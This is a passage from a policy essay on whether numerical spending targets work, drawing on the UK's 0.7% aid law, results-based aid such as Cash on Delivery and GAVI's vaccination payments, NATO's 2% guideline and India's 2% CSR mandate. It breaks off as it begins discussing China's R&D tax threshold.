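A share of donors' income cannot measure need, but it can help divide the cost among donors once somebody has worked out the total. Clemens and Moss also accept that it is a fair indicator of how generous a donor is. The total, however, is hard to work out. In 2005 the two best-known estimates of the cost of the UN's development goals implied aid of about 0.35% of rich countries' GDP, and a third put it at 0.54%. Muniz and Ferreira used a later UNCTAD estimate of the investment developing countries needed for the next set of goals. They calculated that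 the public share, which includes aid but isn't limited to it, came to 3.42% of donors' GDP in 2014.

The estimates differ because they cover different goals and assume different things about what money can achieve. Clemens and Moss admit that nobody understands the effects of aid well enough to calculate how much is needed accurately. Estimating need is a better way to think about aid than picking a percentage, but a finance minister who wants to give less can choose a low estimate.

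### The House of Lords report

In March 2012 the Economic Affairs Committee of Britain's House of Lords recommended that the government drop its plan to spend 0.7% of national income on aid from 2013. Britain had spent 0.56% in 2010. The committee also strongly opposed putting the target into law (UK Parliament, *Government should abandon 0.7% aid target according to Lords Committee*, 2012).

The committee objected mostly to the incentives the target created. It argued that the target made reaching 0.7% matter more than whether the aid worked, and endangered quality, value for money and accountability (Mann, 2012, *UK should abandon 0.7% aid target, say peers*). The speed of the planned increase made this worse. Aid had to rise by 37% by 2015 while ministers were cutting most other spending, according to UK Parliament's *Should government abandon development aid target?* (2012).

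One member told the Lords in October that he would happily spend 0.7% but doubted that Britain could do so without substantial waste, overheads and fraud. He insisted that the committee wanted neither to cut nor to freeze aid, according to Parallel Parliament's *EAC Report* (2012). So the committee's complaint was about how success was measured, and it exempted humanitarian aid.

Andrew Mitchell, the International Development Secretary, answered on the day of publication that the government "makes no apologies" for keeping its commitments. In *The power of the UK's aid target*, he called 0.7% an internationally agreed target, a description Clemens and Moss had disputed.

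The government's formal reply was more accommodating. It accepted 20 of the committee's 28 recommendations, partly accepted four and rejected four, a peer told the House in a debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament. The government even wrote that 0.7% was "not a central plank of aid policy". A committee member welcomed the clarification but said the government had given the opposite impression. His criticism was fair, since the government still planned to make the figure legally binding.

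Baroness Northover, replying for the government in October, said she had read 700 pages of the committee's evidence over the weekend and was not sure it supported the committee's conclusions. In March, the campaign group Publish What You Fund had complained in *Lords' report on UK aid fails to consider available evidence* (2012) that the committee had neither used nor cited the detailed spending data that Britain's aid ministry was by then publishing. The committee's warnings were plausible, but they were forecasts, and later evidence is needed to show whether officials waste money in the rush to hit a year-end figure.

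Several members of the committee were still opposing the bill that became the aid target Act when the Lords debated amendments to it in February 2015. They proposed many changes, and Hansard records one of them describing these as making the bill "somewhat less bad".

### Who spends a protected budget

The Center for Global Development's *Hitting 0.7 For 0.7's Sake* (2021) uses Goodhart's law to argue against the target. Its author had worked on the team that advised on the proposed law at the Department for International Development (DFID), then Britain's aid ministry. The author does not object to the amount and thinks 0.7% may even be too low, since most recipients could use much more aid if donors gave it well.

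The objection is to spending 0.7% of national income on aid just to reach the target. Some countries give that much because their politicians value development, and these countries tend to give good aid. Copying their percentage does not give another government the same priorities. Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind of problem causal failure.

As a result, the author expects other ministries, which are nearly always short of money, to find reasons to claim part of the protected budget, often for security, migration or trade. The author also expects the country's existing aid to get no better, because the target applies only to the total. This did little harm in Britain, where the author considers the existing programmes strong, but would matter more in France, whose aid was not well directed to poor people and poor countries.

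The author's main worry is that the target permanently shifts power to other ministries, which keep their share when a later government cuts aid, at the expense of the best development work. How much harm this does depends on how long the target lasts. Suppose, for illustration, that a development ministry spends £100 and each pound does 3 units of good, for a total of 300. A target then raises aid to £140, with £10 of the increase going to the development ministry and £30 to other ministries, which do 1 unit of good per pound. The total rises to 110 × 3 + 30 × 1 = 360. If a new government then cuts aid back to £100 and the other ministries keep their £30, the development ministry is left with £70 and the total falls to 70 × 3 + 30 × 1 = 240, below the original 300.

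The country gains 60 units in each year that the target holds and loses 60 in each year after the cut, so ten years of the target followed by five years after the cut would still leave it 300 units ahead. These figures also depend on aid staying at £100 without the target. If the new government would otherwise have cut aid from £100 to £80, all spent by the development ministry, the total would have been 240 units with or without the target, and the target would have done no lasting harm.

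### What happened in Britain

The case against the target relies on a chart of British aid by department. Between 2010 and 2013, when a law requiring the government to meet the target had little chance of passing, the share spent by departments other than the Department for International Development hardly changed. It jumped in 2014, when the government backed Michael Moore's bill to create that law, and rose faster after the Act passed in 2015. The Home Office, the Foreign Office and the business department were among those whose shares grew. In November 2015 the government's new aid strategy made poverty reduction one of four aims; previously it had been the overriding aim.

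According to the author, DFID staff commonly thought that other departments' programmes were badly run and less useful for development, but accepted them in exchange for a protected budget. DFID lent some of its own staff to help manage the programmes. DFID's staff were not neutral judges of rival departments, but the author adds that independent evaluations also rated DFID's work much higher.

The timing fits the argument, and the author rules out the Brexit vote of 2016 as an alternative explanation because most of the shift happened before it. But austerity had been squeezing unprotected departments since 2010, so by 2014 they had more reason to look for money elsewhere. The author says that the Cabinet was much the same after the Act, but the Liberal Democrats, the party of the bill's sponsor, left the government in May 2015, six months before the new strategy. Rising refugee costs can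 also increase the Home Office's share without any attempt by the department to gain power. These factors don't explain the jump in 2014 very well, but they make the larger shift after 2015 harder to attribute to the Act.

It's also unclear how much aid Britain would have given without the Act. Britain reached 0.7% in 2013, two years before the Act, under a prime minister, chancellor and aid secretary who all believed in development spending, so the Act cannot have caused that increase. It may have kept aid at 0.7% once those ministers had gone, and the author accepts that it protected aid during austerity, though it did not stop the cuts under way when the post appeared in 2021. If aid would have stayed at 0.7% for several years anyway, the Act added no money in those years, and any shift of money it caused between departments did harm without increasing aid.

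The years before the Act do not fit the author's broader claim well. Britain already had a target, because the government had publicly committed itself to 0.7% from 2013. Aid rose by a quarter as a share of national income, but other departments' share of it barely moved. This suggests that the legal guarantee caused the damage and that a public target alone did little harm. The author could reply that departments need a few years to notice a growing budget and design programmes to claim it. One country's figures cannot settle the matter, though a comparison with Sweden or Denmark, which have given at least 0.7% since the 1970s, might. The post does not break down their aid by ministry.

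The author makes a large concession, that a target does more good in the short run because other ministries never take the whole increase. The case against the target therefore depends on what happens after a cut, and on whether campaigners could have achieved more by using their political capital to push for better aid.

The author would rather have the law set the purpose of aid than its amount, with strong outside scrutiny and experts who challenge each spending proposal. Britain had already tried much of this. DFID had a legal duty to reduce poverty, and a parliamentary committee, an independent aid watchdog and the National Audit Office all examined its work. The author considers this duty too weak because the law did not define poverty reduction or require anyone to prove that spending achieved it.

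## The case for paying for results instead

A donor that wants proof that its aid works can withhold the money until it has that proof. It promises to pay a set price for each result, so its total spending depends on how many results it gets. The best-known proposal of this kind is *Cash on Delivery* (Birdsall and Savedoff, 2010).

### How the contract works

In the standard example, a donor pays a government $200 for each additional child who takes a standardised test at the end of primary school, so 10,000 more children would earn it $2 million. Perakis and Savedoff (2014), in *An Introduction to Cash on Delivery Aid for Funders*, list five features of the contract:

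- The donor pays only for an outcome, never for inputs.
- The government has full control over how it gets the outcome and how it uses the money.
- An independent party verifies the count.
- The contract and the results are public.
- The payments add to other aid and domestic spending, and do not replace them.

The government has to fund the first year from its own budget or other aid. The $200 need not cover the full cost of a school place, because Perakis and Savedoff see it as a reward for a government that already wants more children to finish school. The donor can ignore inputs, since a government that builds schools and never staffs them earns nothing. If the government finds a cheap way to keep girls in class, it keeps the difference between the payment and what it spent.

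Taking a test is closer to an output than an outcome. Perakis and Savedoff's own examples class completing school as an output and knowledge as the outcome. Paying for each pass instead would reward knowledge more directly, but it would tempt examiners to lower the pass mark and teachers to neglect pupils with no chance of reaching it.

Cash on Delivery also fits badly with a spending target, because the donor cannot know in advance how much it will spend. If a government earns only £4 million of a possible £10 million, a donor that must reach 0.7% has to find another use for the other £6 million before the year ends.

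### The British pilots

DFID ran the first programme modelled directly on the proposal, in Ethiopia from 2012 to 2014. According to Perakis and Savedoff, DFID paid the education ministry for each student above a baseline who took the grade 10 exam and for each who passed. It paid £50 to £100 per student, with more for girls and for students in the country's "emerging regions". Total payments were capped at £10 million a year.

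*Pilot Project of Results Based Aid in the Education Sector in Ethiopia*, a page from FCDO, the ministry that replaced DFID, gives two inconsistent sets of targets. One totals about 191,000 more students taking the exam and 177,000 more passing, and the other totals about 214,000 and 168,000. At £75 for each additional student taking the exam and £75 for each additional pass, either set would have cost between £27 million and £29 million, close to the three-year maximum of £30 million.

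A second pilot, in Rwanda, paid for more pupils completing primary, lower secondary and upper secondary school, and for better English among teachers. DFID commissioned outside evaluations of both pilots. DFID's *Response to Evaluation Report* describes the Ethiopian pilot as a test of "a previously untested theory of change".

Exam counts alone could not show how many extra students the payments produced, because some would have taken the exam anyway. Suppose 100,000 students take an exam and the number is already growing by 5% a year. With a fixed baseline of 100,000, the government could claim for about 31,000 extra students over three years without changing anything, which at £75 each comes to £2.3 million. A baseline that rises by 5% a year would remove this windfall. But the donor and the government would then have to agree on a forecast, and the government would have better information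 and a reason to make the forecast low.

Donors have also rarely tried the full proposal. Green (2015), in *Where have we got to on 'results-based aid', 'cash on delivery' etc?*, noted that the name kept changing, apparently because the programmes did not meet all the book's criteria. Their results, good or bad, are therefore weak evidence about the original design.

A later programme in Ethiopia raised another problem. Some of the reforms that donors had tied money to had stalled since 2018, according to the University of Cambridge's *Poorly conceived payment-on-results funding threatens to undermine education aid* (2022). Pauline Rose, an education researcher at the university, said it was unclear who would be responsible for the missing results or what funding the government might get. Under a strict contract, it would get nothing. Paying for results moves the risk of war, drought or bad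 luck from the donor to a much poorer government.

### Paying for vaccinations

The vaccine alliance GAVI had started paying for results a decade earlier. From 2000 it offered governments $20 for each additional child who received three doses of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis. It based the payments on the governments' own administrative records.

*Tracking progress towards universal childhood immunisation and the impact of global initiatives* (Lim, Stein and colleagues, 2008) compared official vaccination figures with household surveys, in which interviewers ask mothers or other carers which vaccines a child has had. The 51 countries that received payments reported 13.9 million additional vaccinated children. The surveys implied 7.4 million, with an uncertainty range of 5.7 to 9.2 million. GAVI had paid $290 million, or about $39 for each additional child in the surveys,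 which was nearly twice the agreed price. The survey figures would have justified about $150 million.

Official figures had also been too high during an earlier vaccination campaign, so a gap alone does not show that the payments caused it. Lim and colleagues found that the gap was larger where and when GAVI was paying, after allowing for lasting differences between countries and for changes that affected all of them. In Niger and Mali, two of the worst cases, official coverage was almost 100% when survey estimates were closer to 50%, according to *Tracking progress towards universal childhood immunisation and the impact of global initiatives*, a summary from IHME, the institute that did the research.

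Ruth Levine of the Center for Global Development pointed out that surveys probably miss some vaccinations, because mothers forget, while clinics count some that never happened. She thought the true number usually lay between the two. If it lay exactly halfway, GAVI overpaid by about $77 million instead of $140 million. Another post from the center, *Can the Overestimation of Vaccination Rates Be Better Explained?* (2008), objected that Lim and colleagues had filled gaps in their data with complicated and poorly described estimates. It also noted that eight countries had reported smaller gains than the surveys found, which would be odd if officials were falsifying figures for money.

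These are good reasons to doubt the exact size of the overpayment, but weaker reasons to doubt that payments inflated the figures, because forgetful mothers would produce a gap with or without GAVI.

Sandefur and Glassman (2014), in *The Political Economy of Bad Data*, also found that GAVI's payments pushed up reported vaccination coverage. Center for Global Development's *Why African Stats Are Often Wrong* puts the overestimate at 5% across 41 African countries. The post also describes Sandefur and Glassman's comparison of official school enrolment with 46 surveys in 21 African countries. The gap was 2.4 percentage points before governments abolished school fees, and it grew by roughly 10 points afterwards. Schools that had lived on fees now received a government grant for each pupil, so they had a reason to report more pupils. Governments had misinformed donors about vaccination, but here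 schools misinformed their own governments, so even an honest minister could send a donor false figures.

Levine concluded that GAVI could keep using incentives but needed better checks, and perhaps penalties for persistent gaming. This is a fair defence of Cash on Delivery, which requires an independent count. Some results are easy to check independently. European donors to the Amazon Fund, for example, pay for reductions in deforestation that can be confirmed with satellite images, which local officials can't alter.

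School test results are harder to verify. The economist Abhijeet Singh audited a test that about 7 million students a year take in the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh and found that cheating had severely inflated the scores, especially those of the weakest students. Independent verification would often require outsiders to run the tests or surveys themselves. Donors have been slow to invest in better data. In a later post, the Center for Global Development found little evidence that the quality of official vaccination figures had improved in recent years.

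Even an accurate count of vaccinations does not show whether the aid made any difference. *The Impact of Gavi on Vaccination Rates* (2015) compared countries on either side of the income limit for GAVI's help. It found that the aid displaced other vaccination efforts and did not raise coverage for cheap, existing vaccines, though it may have had large effects for some newer and more expensive ones. These estimates cover all of GAVI's aid, not just the payments per child, and apply only to countries near the limit. Still, they suggest that a donor can pay for real vaccinations that would mostly have happened anyway.

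### Results that take years

Better checks can stop false reports, but they don't help valuable work that produces no countable result before the next report is due. Drawing on his time as head of USAID, then the American government's main aid agency, Natsios (2010) argued in *The Clash of the Counter-bureaucracy and Development* that the aid programmes easiest to measure are the least likely to transform a country. A charity can vaccinate a district's children and report the number straight away. Teaching the local health ministry to do it is slower and less certain, but the ministry will still be there when the aid ends.

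Natsios thought demands for quick, measurable results had pushed American aid towards health. Health's share of the aid budget rose from about 6% in 1995 to nearly 30% in 2008, while governance and the rule of law received 8% in 2009, or 4% without Afghanistan and Iraq. USAID staff considered scholarships their most successful programme. The agency awarded 17,000 to 18,000 in the 1980s, but by 2010 it was awarding fewer than 1,000 a year.

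Natsios only suspects that measurement explains the rise in health spending, and he offers other reasons: health aid is popular, and no one lobbies against it. The shift may also have been good, since a program that demonstrably saves children has a strong claim on the money.

His best examples suggest that the main problem is timing. USAID staff told him in 2001 that a network of Afghan clinics would need six or seven years to show measurable results. By 2008 child mortality was 26% lower than when the Taliban fell, although that figure alone cannot show how much the clinics contributed. He also cites a study covering 20 years of USAID's democracy programmes, which found a positive effect that often appeared years after the funding. Researchers could detect these results, but a contract with annual payments would have missed them.

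Natsios was just as critical of the accounting and procurement rules that kept USAID's staff busy documenting inputs, so he was not defending spending targets.

### Leaving room for judgement

In *When Reporting Undermines Performance*, Honig (2019) examined more than 9,000 projects that nine aid agencies ran in 140 countries. He wanted to know whether agencies under tight political control, whose managers need numbers to show their legislators or boards, do worse in unstable countries. He measured each agency's autonomy, used a state fragility index to estimate how unpredictable each country was, and compared project ratings on a six-point scale.

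All the agencies did worse in more fragile states, but the drop was much larger for those with little autonomy. Honig's model predicts a rating more than half a point lower in a country like Nigeria than in one like Armenia for the least autonomous agency, but only about 0.06 of a point lower for the most autonomous. Honig argues that field staff need freedom to act on local knowledge when conditions change quickly, and that they won't bother to gather it if their managers won't let them use it.

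Honig compared each agency's projects with its own projects in other countries, so the results cannot show which agency was best overall. The study also covered only nine agencies, and many of the ratings came from the agencies themselves. But the pattern remained when Honig controlled for whether project staff, an internal evaluation unit or an outside contractor had done the rating.

One of Honig's case studies shows how accurate figures can mislead. In the mid-2000s, USAID and DFID both tried to improve local government in South Africa. USAID sent trainers to hold sessions of up to a day and counted the people who came, or "bums on seats", as one official put it. DFID placed advisers in the municipalities for two or three years and let them set the goals they reported against. Honig found very little evidence that USAID's training worked, although its attendance lists would have passed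 an audit because the sessions had taken place. DFID's advisers had limited success too, but they did change how some municipalities operated.

This is stronger evidence against output targets than against Cash on Delivery, which leaves the method to the recipient. A donor could in theory offer to pay for each well-run municipality, but it would first have to define "well-run" precisely enough to set a price.

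A milder approach sets no price on results. The law states the purpose of the aid, and independent evaluators judge whether the aid achieved it, as the critic of Britain's 0.7% law proposed. Evaluators can judge a road and a court system by different criteria, and they can notice harm that nobody thought to put in a contract. But they can also be too lenient. Honig's project ratings, which were supposed to cover relevance, effectiveness, efficiency, sustainability and impact, averaged 4.3 out of 6, and he thinks it highly likely that they were too generous. Cutting the budgets of badly rated projects would make the ratings matter more, but it would also give staff more reason to pressure the evaluators.

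### When inputs are the better target

Natsios borrows a distinction from the political scientist James Q. Wilson, who sorted public agencies by whether managers can observe their staff's work and whether they can observe its results. The examples below come from Natsios's summary of Wilson, and the suggested targets extend it.

| | Results are visible | Results are hard to see |
|---|---|---|
| **Work is visible** | Social Security: target either | Workplace safety regulation: target inputs or activities |
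| **Work is hard to see** | Army engineers: target results | Police, schools and diplomacy: rely mainly on expert judgement |

Some results take years to appear. Few ministers will start a programme for a payment that arrives in seven years, when someone else will probably hold the job, so a donor that wants the work done has to fund it up front.

Sometimes a result is visible but nobody can tell what caused it. Child mortality may fall because of a clinic, a good harvest, higher wages or another donor's vaccines. Paying for the fall would reward governments for good luck, and a competent ministry could lose money after a bad harvest. If the ministry can show that it trained nurses and kept the clinics open, its inputs and outputs are better evidence of what it contributed than the change in mortality.

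Paying for results works worst for rare catastrophes. Suppose a laboratory has a 1% chance of a disastrous accident each year, and precautions costing £1 million a year would halve it. Over ten years, a careless laboratory has about a 90% chance of avoiding an accident and a careful one about a 95% chance, so a clean record is weak evidence that a laboratory took precautions. A bonus for each safe year would have to be £200 million to make the precautions worth their cost, because they raise the chance of earning it by only half a percentage point. A fine of £200 million after an accident would create the same incentive in theory, but the laboratory may not have the money, and a fine would not undo the disaster. It is far cheaper to require the £1 million of precautions and check that the laboratory takes them.

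That requirement works only if the regulator knows which precautions reduce the risk. A government can sensibly count vaccinations without waiting for mortality figures because medical trials have shown that the vaccines prevent disease. Nobody has comparable evidence on how far another million pounds of AI safety research lowers the chance of a catastrophe. A regulator that limited the risk from AI systems directly would not have to choose the right inputs, but it would need a credible way to estimate that risk before anything went wrong.

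## Do targets raise spending, and do floors become ceilings?

The evidence that numerical targets raise spending is mixed. Rich countries have had an aid target since 1970, and on average they now give less than half of it. NATO's European members and Canada have doubled their defence spending since 2014, but they were also worried about Russia. The clearest evidence comes from an Indian law on corporate giving. After it took effect, companies that had given little gave more, and companies that had given a lot gave less.

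### Aid as a share of income

Rich countries gave 0.54% of their income in aid in 1961, before the 0.7% target existed. According to Valerio, they gave 0.32% in 2010 and 0.30% in 2013. The OECD (2026) puts the figure at 0.34% for 2024 and 0.26% for 2025. These comparisons are rough, because the donors' committee has since admitted new members and changed how it counts loans. But the new way of counting loans added only 1.6% to the 2025 total, so it can't explain much of the difference.

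A few countries did much better than the average.

| Donor | First year at 0.7% | Later record | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 1974 (1976 on revised figures) | Met it every year to 2013 | 0.85% |
| Netherlands | 1975 | Met it every year to 2012 | Below 0.7% |
| Norway | 1976 | Met it every year to 2013 | 1.03% |
| Denmark | 1978 | Met it in 2013 | 0.72% |
| Finland | 1991 | Had not met it again by 2013 | Below 0.7% |
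| Luxembourg | 2000 | Gave 1% in 2012 and 2013 | 0.99% |
| Britain | 2013 | Met it every year to 2020 | Below 0.7% |

Only 15 countries have ever reached the UN's 0.7% aid target, according to Prospect's *Foreign aid in numbers*. Four did so within eight years of the UN resolution, and Valerio thinks the target worked politically in Europe. Its effect has been weaker across the EU as a whole. EU governments promised in 2005 to reach 0.7% by 2015, but in 2025 the 23 on the donors' committee together gave 0.42% of their national income.

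Aid fell by 23.1% in real terms in 2025, to $174.3 billion, the largest annual drop on record, according to the OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026). The United States, which had long refused to accept the target, cut its aid by 57% and accounted for three quarters of the fall. This implies that total aid from all other donors fell by 8% or 9%. The four donors above 0.7% all increased their aid, by between 1.7% (Norway) and 9.6% (Sweden).

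This pattern would appear if the target protected aid, but it would also appear if Norwegian and Swedish voters cared more about aid, since their governments would then be more likely both to meet a target and to keep spending in a bad year. The totals can't distinguish between these explanations, but they do show that most donors have been able to ignore the target for half a century. The OECD expected aid to fall by another 5.8% in 2026, and *Aid is shrinking* (Otterstedt and De Fraia, 2026) cites a later projection of 6.9%.

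### What a legal guarantee was worth

Britain offers better evidence of what a target can do for a single donor. According to DevelopmentAid's *UK to reduce aid to 0.3% of gross national income from 2027*, British aid rose to 0.7% of national income by 2013, while the average for all donors slipped, and British aid stayed at 0.7% every year until 2020. Britain seems to have treated the target as a ceiling as well as a floor, since a government that treated it only as a minimum would probably have exceeded it in some years.

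The 2015 Act did not stop the government from reducing aid to 0.5% in 2021, citing the economic effects of the pandemic. In 2025 a new government announced that it would raise defence spending to 2.6% of GDP by 2027 and pay for this by cutting aid to 0.3%, the lowest share since 1999, according to the Hansard Society, a charity that studies Parliament. Prospect quotes estimates that British aid will be £9.2 billion in 2027, compared with £15.4 billion if the share had stayed at 0.5%.

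Neither government sought to repeal the Act. Ministers have instead relied on its provision for years when the target is missed. When they reported missing the target in 2024, they said that the Act "envisages situations" in which a departure may be necessary, including because of economic circumstances (statement reproduced in Parallel Parliament, 2025). The Hansard Society asked whether the Act permits a government to plan to miss the target, and whether a ministerial statement can in effect override a law that both Houses passed.

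In practice, a government can miss the aid target year after year. The duty to explain a missed target to Parliament would make sense for a government that fell short by accident in a bad year. But by 2027 Britain will have missed the target for seven years in a row, after meeting it for six under the Act. The prospect of a minister's uncomfortable day in Parliament was never likely to deter a government that wanted £6 billion a year for defence.

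The cut is officially temporary. A minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Development Aid* (2026) says aid will stay at 0.3% until "fiscal circumstances allow" a return to 0.7%. But in *UK aid spending to 2029*, the Independent Commission for Aid Impact, Britain's aid watchdog, found no evidence in the government's spending figures of planning for a return. The development minister has called the lower level the "new normal".

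The Act may still have delayed the cuts, since a government without a legal target might have reduced aid earlier, for example in 2017.

### NATO's 2% guideline

In 2006, NATO's defence ministers first agreed on a defence spending target of 2% of GDP, which was meant to be easy to meet. Staff at NATO's headquarters had noticed that the median ally spent 2.05% between 1991 and 2003, so half the members were already above the target, according to Friends of Europe's *Why NATO’s defence pledge matters*. The aim was to get the other half to spend more. By 2014 only three of the 28 allies were above 2%.

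The allies renewed the promise at their 2014 summit in Wales, a few months after Russia annexed Crimea. Countries below 2% agreed only to stop cutting military spending and to "aim to move towards" 2% within a decade. Carnegie Europe (2015) argued that the drafters had worded the commitments so that most governments could meet them without changing much.

Progress was slow for eight years and then very fast. Seven of the 30 allies met the guideline in 2022, according to The Japan Times (2023). Eight allies were still short in 2024, according to the NATO Association of Canada's *NATO’s Defence Spending Surge Is a Smart Move*. Every ally except Iceland, which is exempt because it has no armed forces, reported at least 2% in 2025, according to NATO's annual report. Euronews (2025) gives the combined share for Europe and Canada as 1.40% of GDP in 2014, 1.99% in 2024 and 2.27% in 2025. Their real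 spending rose by 106% between 2014 and 2025, more than the share of GDP did, because their economies also grew.

### How much was due to Russia

The effects of the guideline and the threat on spending are hard to separate, because the allies made the Wales pledge in response to Russia's annexation of Crimea. In *NATO Burden Sharing after the Wales Summit*, Haesebrouck (2022) studied the first five years after the pledge, before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. He looked for combinations of conditions that go with a particular outcome. He found that the threat from Russia was the allies' most important incentive to spend more, while tight budgets held some of them back. Right-leaning governments with money to spare made moderate efforts even when they faced little threat.

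Comparing allies explains why some did more than others, but it can't show whether the pledge mattered, because every ally had made the same pledge. If the pledge had raised everyone's spending by the same amount, the comparison would not have revealed it.

From 2006 to 2014, NATO allies had the 2% guideline but little fear of Russia, and most of them ended up below it. The financial crisis was partly to blame, but the guideline alone clearly wasn't enough to keep spending up. From 2014 to 2022, they had a firmer pledge and faced a moderate threat, and the number of countries at 2% rose from three to seven. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, all the rest reached 2% within three years. By then, Donald Trump was also hinting that the United States might leave the alliance, and in 2023 the allies had replaced their loose wording with a commitment to "at least 2%".

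Fear of Russia does not explain everything, however. The Brussels Times' *Big rise in defence spending by NATO members in 2025* lists Spain, Portugal, Canada, Belgium and Albania as having spent exactly 2%. None of them has a land border with Russia, and Belgium once planned to spend about 0.5% by 2019. Five governments are unlikely to have chosen the same figure if each had worked out how much defence it needed. The target must have affected where they stopped, and it probably raised their spending, because governments that felt less threatened would otherwise have had little reason to spend that much. Trump's pressure may have been the real cause, but he needed a specific target to press them to meet.

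These five countries had only just reached the 2% floor, so it is too early to call it a ceiling. Allies close to Russia spent well above 2%, with Poland at 4.3%, Lithuania at 4% and Latvia at 3.74%.

At The Hague in June 2025, NATO allies set a new target of 5% of GDP by 2035. At least 3.5% is for core defence and up to 1.5% is for related spending, such as protecting infrastructure and networks (NATO, 2026). The alliance will review progress in 2029. Governments must also submit annual plans, which deal with one weakness of the Wales pledge, that it let governments leave the hard choices to their successors.

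Poland, Lithuania and Latvia already meet the 3.5% part. Europe and Canada as a whole need to add about 1.2 percentage points in ten years, having added 0.9 in the previous eleven. A third of that increase came in 2025 alone, so the pace is feasible if they can keep it up. In July 2026 ICDS (2026), an Estonian think tank, judged that the allies were generally on their way but still faced financial and political obstacles. A rising budget also doesn't guarantee better armed forces, and ICDS pointed to the cancellation of major projects, including Europe's Future Combat Air System.

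Britain's aid cut, which helps fund extra defence spending, moves the country closer to NATO's target but further from the aid target that the OECD tracks. A target can raise spending on its own purpose by taking money from something equally valuable, and anyone who looks at only one of the totals will miss this.

### India's 2% rule

Since April 2014, larger Indian companies have had to spend at least 2% of their average profits over the previous three years on social causes such as education, health and the environment. The law covers any company with a net profit above 50 million rupees (about $770,000), sales above 10 billion rupees or net worth above 5 billion rupees. A company that spends less than 2% must explain why. Two years after the law took effect, 37 of the 100 largest companies were still below 2%, according to Columbia Business School.

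Researchers can learn more from this law than from the aid and defence targets, because it exempted smaller companies. *The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility* (Dharmapala and Khanna, 2016) compared changes in giving at covered and exempt companies, using nearly 4,000 firms between 2012 and 2015. Giving rose by about 6 million rupees more per firm at covered companies than at exempt ones, and the share of companies giving anything rose by about 33 percentage points more.

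Most companies did not have to report their giving before the law, and Dharmapala and Khanna treated missing figures as zero. Some of the apparent increase may therefore be giving that companies were already doing but had not reported. When they looked only at firms that had published figures, they still found an increase, of about 9.7 million rupees.

The largest 100 companies avoid this problem because India's securities regulator made them disclose their giving a year early. Dharmapala and Khanna found complete figures for 55 of these companies that were profitable.

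| | Firms | Share of profit, 2014 | Share of profit, 2015 | Total, 2014 (billion rupees) | Total, 2015 (billion rupees) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2% before the law | 45 | 0.8% | 1.5% | 14.1 | 22.6 |
| At or above 2% before the law | 10 | 2.7% | 2.2% | 16.4 | 13.0 |
| All | 55 | 1.15% | About 1.6% | 30.6 | 35.6 |

Total giving rose by 16%. The 45 less generous firms gave 8.5 billion rupees more, but the ten more generous firms gave 3.4 billion less, offsetting two fifths of that increase. Before the law, those ten firms had given more than the other 45 combined, so even a modest percentage cut in their giving amounted to a large sum.

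A minimum can raise compliance much more than it raises giving if companies that gave more cut back to the minimum. For example, ten companies might each make a profit of £100 million, with eight giving £1 million each and two giving £5.5 million each, for a total of £19 million. If the government then required each company to give 2% of its profit, and every company gave exactly £2 million, a minister could truthfully announce that compliance had risen from 20% to 100%, but total giving would have risen only from £19 million to £20 million.

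### Did the law cause the cuts?

The ten generous firms might have cut back anyway. Companies that give an unusually large amount one year often give a more normal amount the next, and the law covered all of the largest companies, so there was no control group among them. Dharmapala and Khanna tested this explanation with the 45 firms below 2%. If giving had been drifting back to its typical level of about 1%, firms between 1% and 2% should have given less, but they increased their giving by 0.4 percentage points.

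That test doesn't tell us much about the ten firms at the top, whose giving could have fallen simply because the previous year was exceptional. The distribution of giving is more convincing. In 2014 the firms were widely spread out, but in 2015 many of them clustered at 2%, some after raising their giving and others after cutting it. Ordinary fluctuations would not have produced a cluster at the percentage set in the law.

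*Does a Government Mandate Crowd Out Voluntary Corporate Social Responsibility?* (Rajgopal and Tantri, 2023) compared generous companies covered by the law with generous companies too small to be covered. According to a summary of the study, *How a Mandate Shrunk India Inc's Voluntary Philanthropy* (Tantri, 2023), average giving among covered companies that had given more than 2% fell from 10.8% of profits to about 3.6%. Generous companies outside the law also cut back sharply, so the law can't be blamed for the whole fall. Relative to them, the covered companies reduced their giving by about 30% of its earlier level. The 30% refers to rupees and the larger drop to shares of profit, so the two aren't strictly comparable.

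Published summaries of this research disagree about total giving. Tantri reports that it rose by 82%, while Columbia Business School's *What Happens When CSR Is Mandated?* (2022) claims that the law reduced it. The Columbia brief cites a 33% fall, but that figure covers only companies that had been generous before the law. An increase is more plausible and agrees with Dharmapala and Khanna's findings for the largest firms. However, the 82% figure compares giving before and after the law, so it may include growth that would have happened anyway.

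Some of the extra money may also have come from the public. An author writing for India CSR compared companies just above and just below the law's thresholds, and found that those just above paid less tax, by close to the additional amount the law made them spend. This finding comes from a working paper and needs confirmation. If it is right, the law largely moved money from the government's budget to causes that companies chose.

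### Why generous companies cut back

Dharmapala and Khanna's main explanation is reputation. Suppose good companies give 4% and bad ones give nothing, so customers can tell them apart. Once the law makes the bad companies give 2%, a good company might have to give 8% to stand out as clearly as before. It may decide that isn't worth the money and give only 2%. Rajgopal and Tantri's results fit this account. The formerly generous companies increased their advertising by about 25%, and the increase roughly matched what they had saved on giving.

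A simpler explanation is that people take a stated minimum as a guide to the right amount. *Is 2% the Solution?* (Desai, Pingali and Tripathy, 2015) reports an experiment in which participants gave less to charity when the researchers specified a minimum than when they didn't. In a second experiment, participants deciding on a company's social spending chose a lower amount under the 2% rule than without it. They had no customers or shareholders to face, so the effect doesn't depend on reputation, though it may be weaker in real companies.

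The two explanations lead to different predictions for other targets. Luxembourg still gives about as much aid as it did in 2012, but its giving should have fallen towards 0.7% if any stated minimum pulls spending down towards it. Reputation fits the aid record better, because so few countries give even 0.7% that a government giving 1% still stands out as generous. A minimum is more likely to become a ceiling when nearly everyone has to meet it, because meeting it then earns no credit and exceeding it earns less than it used to.

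## Is the new money real? Evidence on relabelling

Indian companies, aid donors and NATO allies all report their own spending and make the first decision about what counts. Part of any reported increase may therefore be relabelling. This is hard to measure because a firm that relabels skilfully publishes the same figures as a firm that spent the money. Researchers got around this problem in China by using the tax returns of hundreds of thousands of companies. For public budgets, the best evidence comes from auditors and watchdogs, but it is less exact, partly because auditors and governments often disagree about what should count.

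### Chinese firms at the threshold

China's InnoCom programme gave a 15% corporate tax rate to firms whose research and development (R&D) spending reached a set share of their sales. This was a tax rule, not a public pledge, but it put similar pressure on firms to reach a percentage. Until 2008 the threshold was 5% for every firm. A reform that year changed it to 6% for firms with annual sales below 50 million yuan, 4% for those between 50 and 200 million, and 3% for larger ones. Firms that fell short generally paid 25%.

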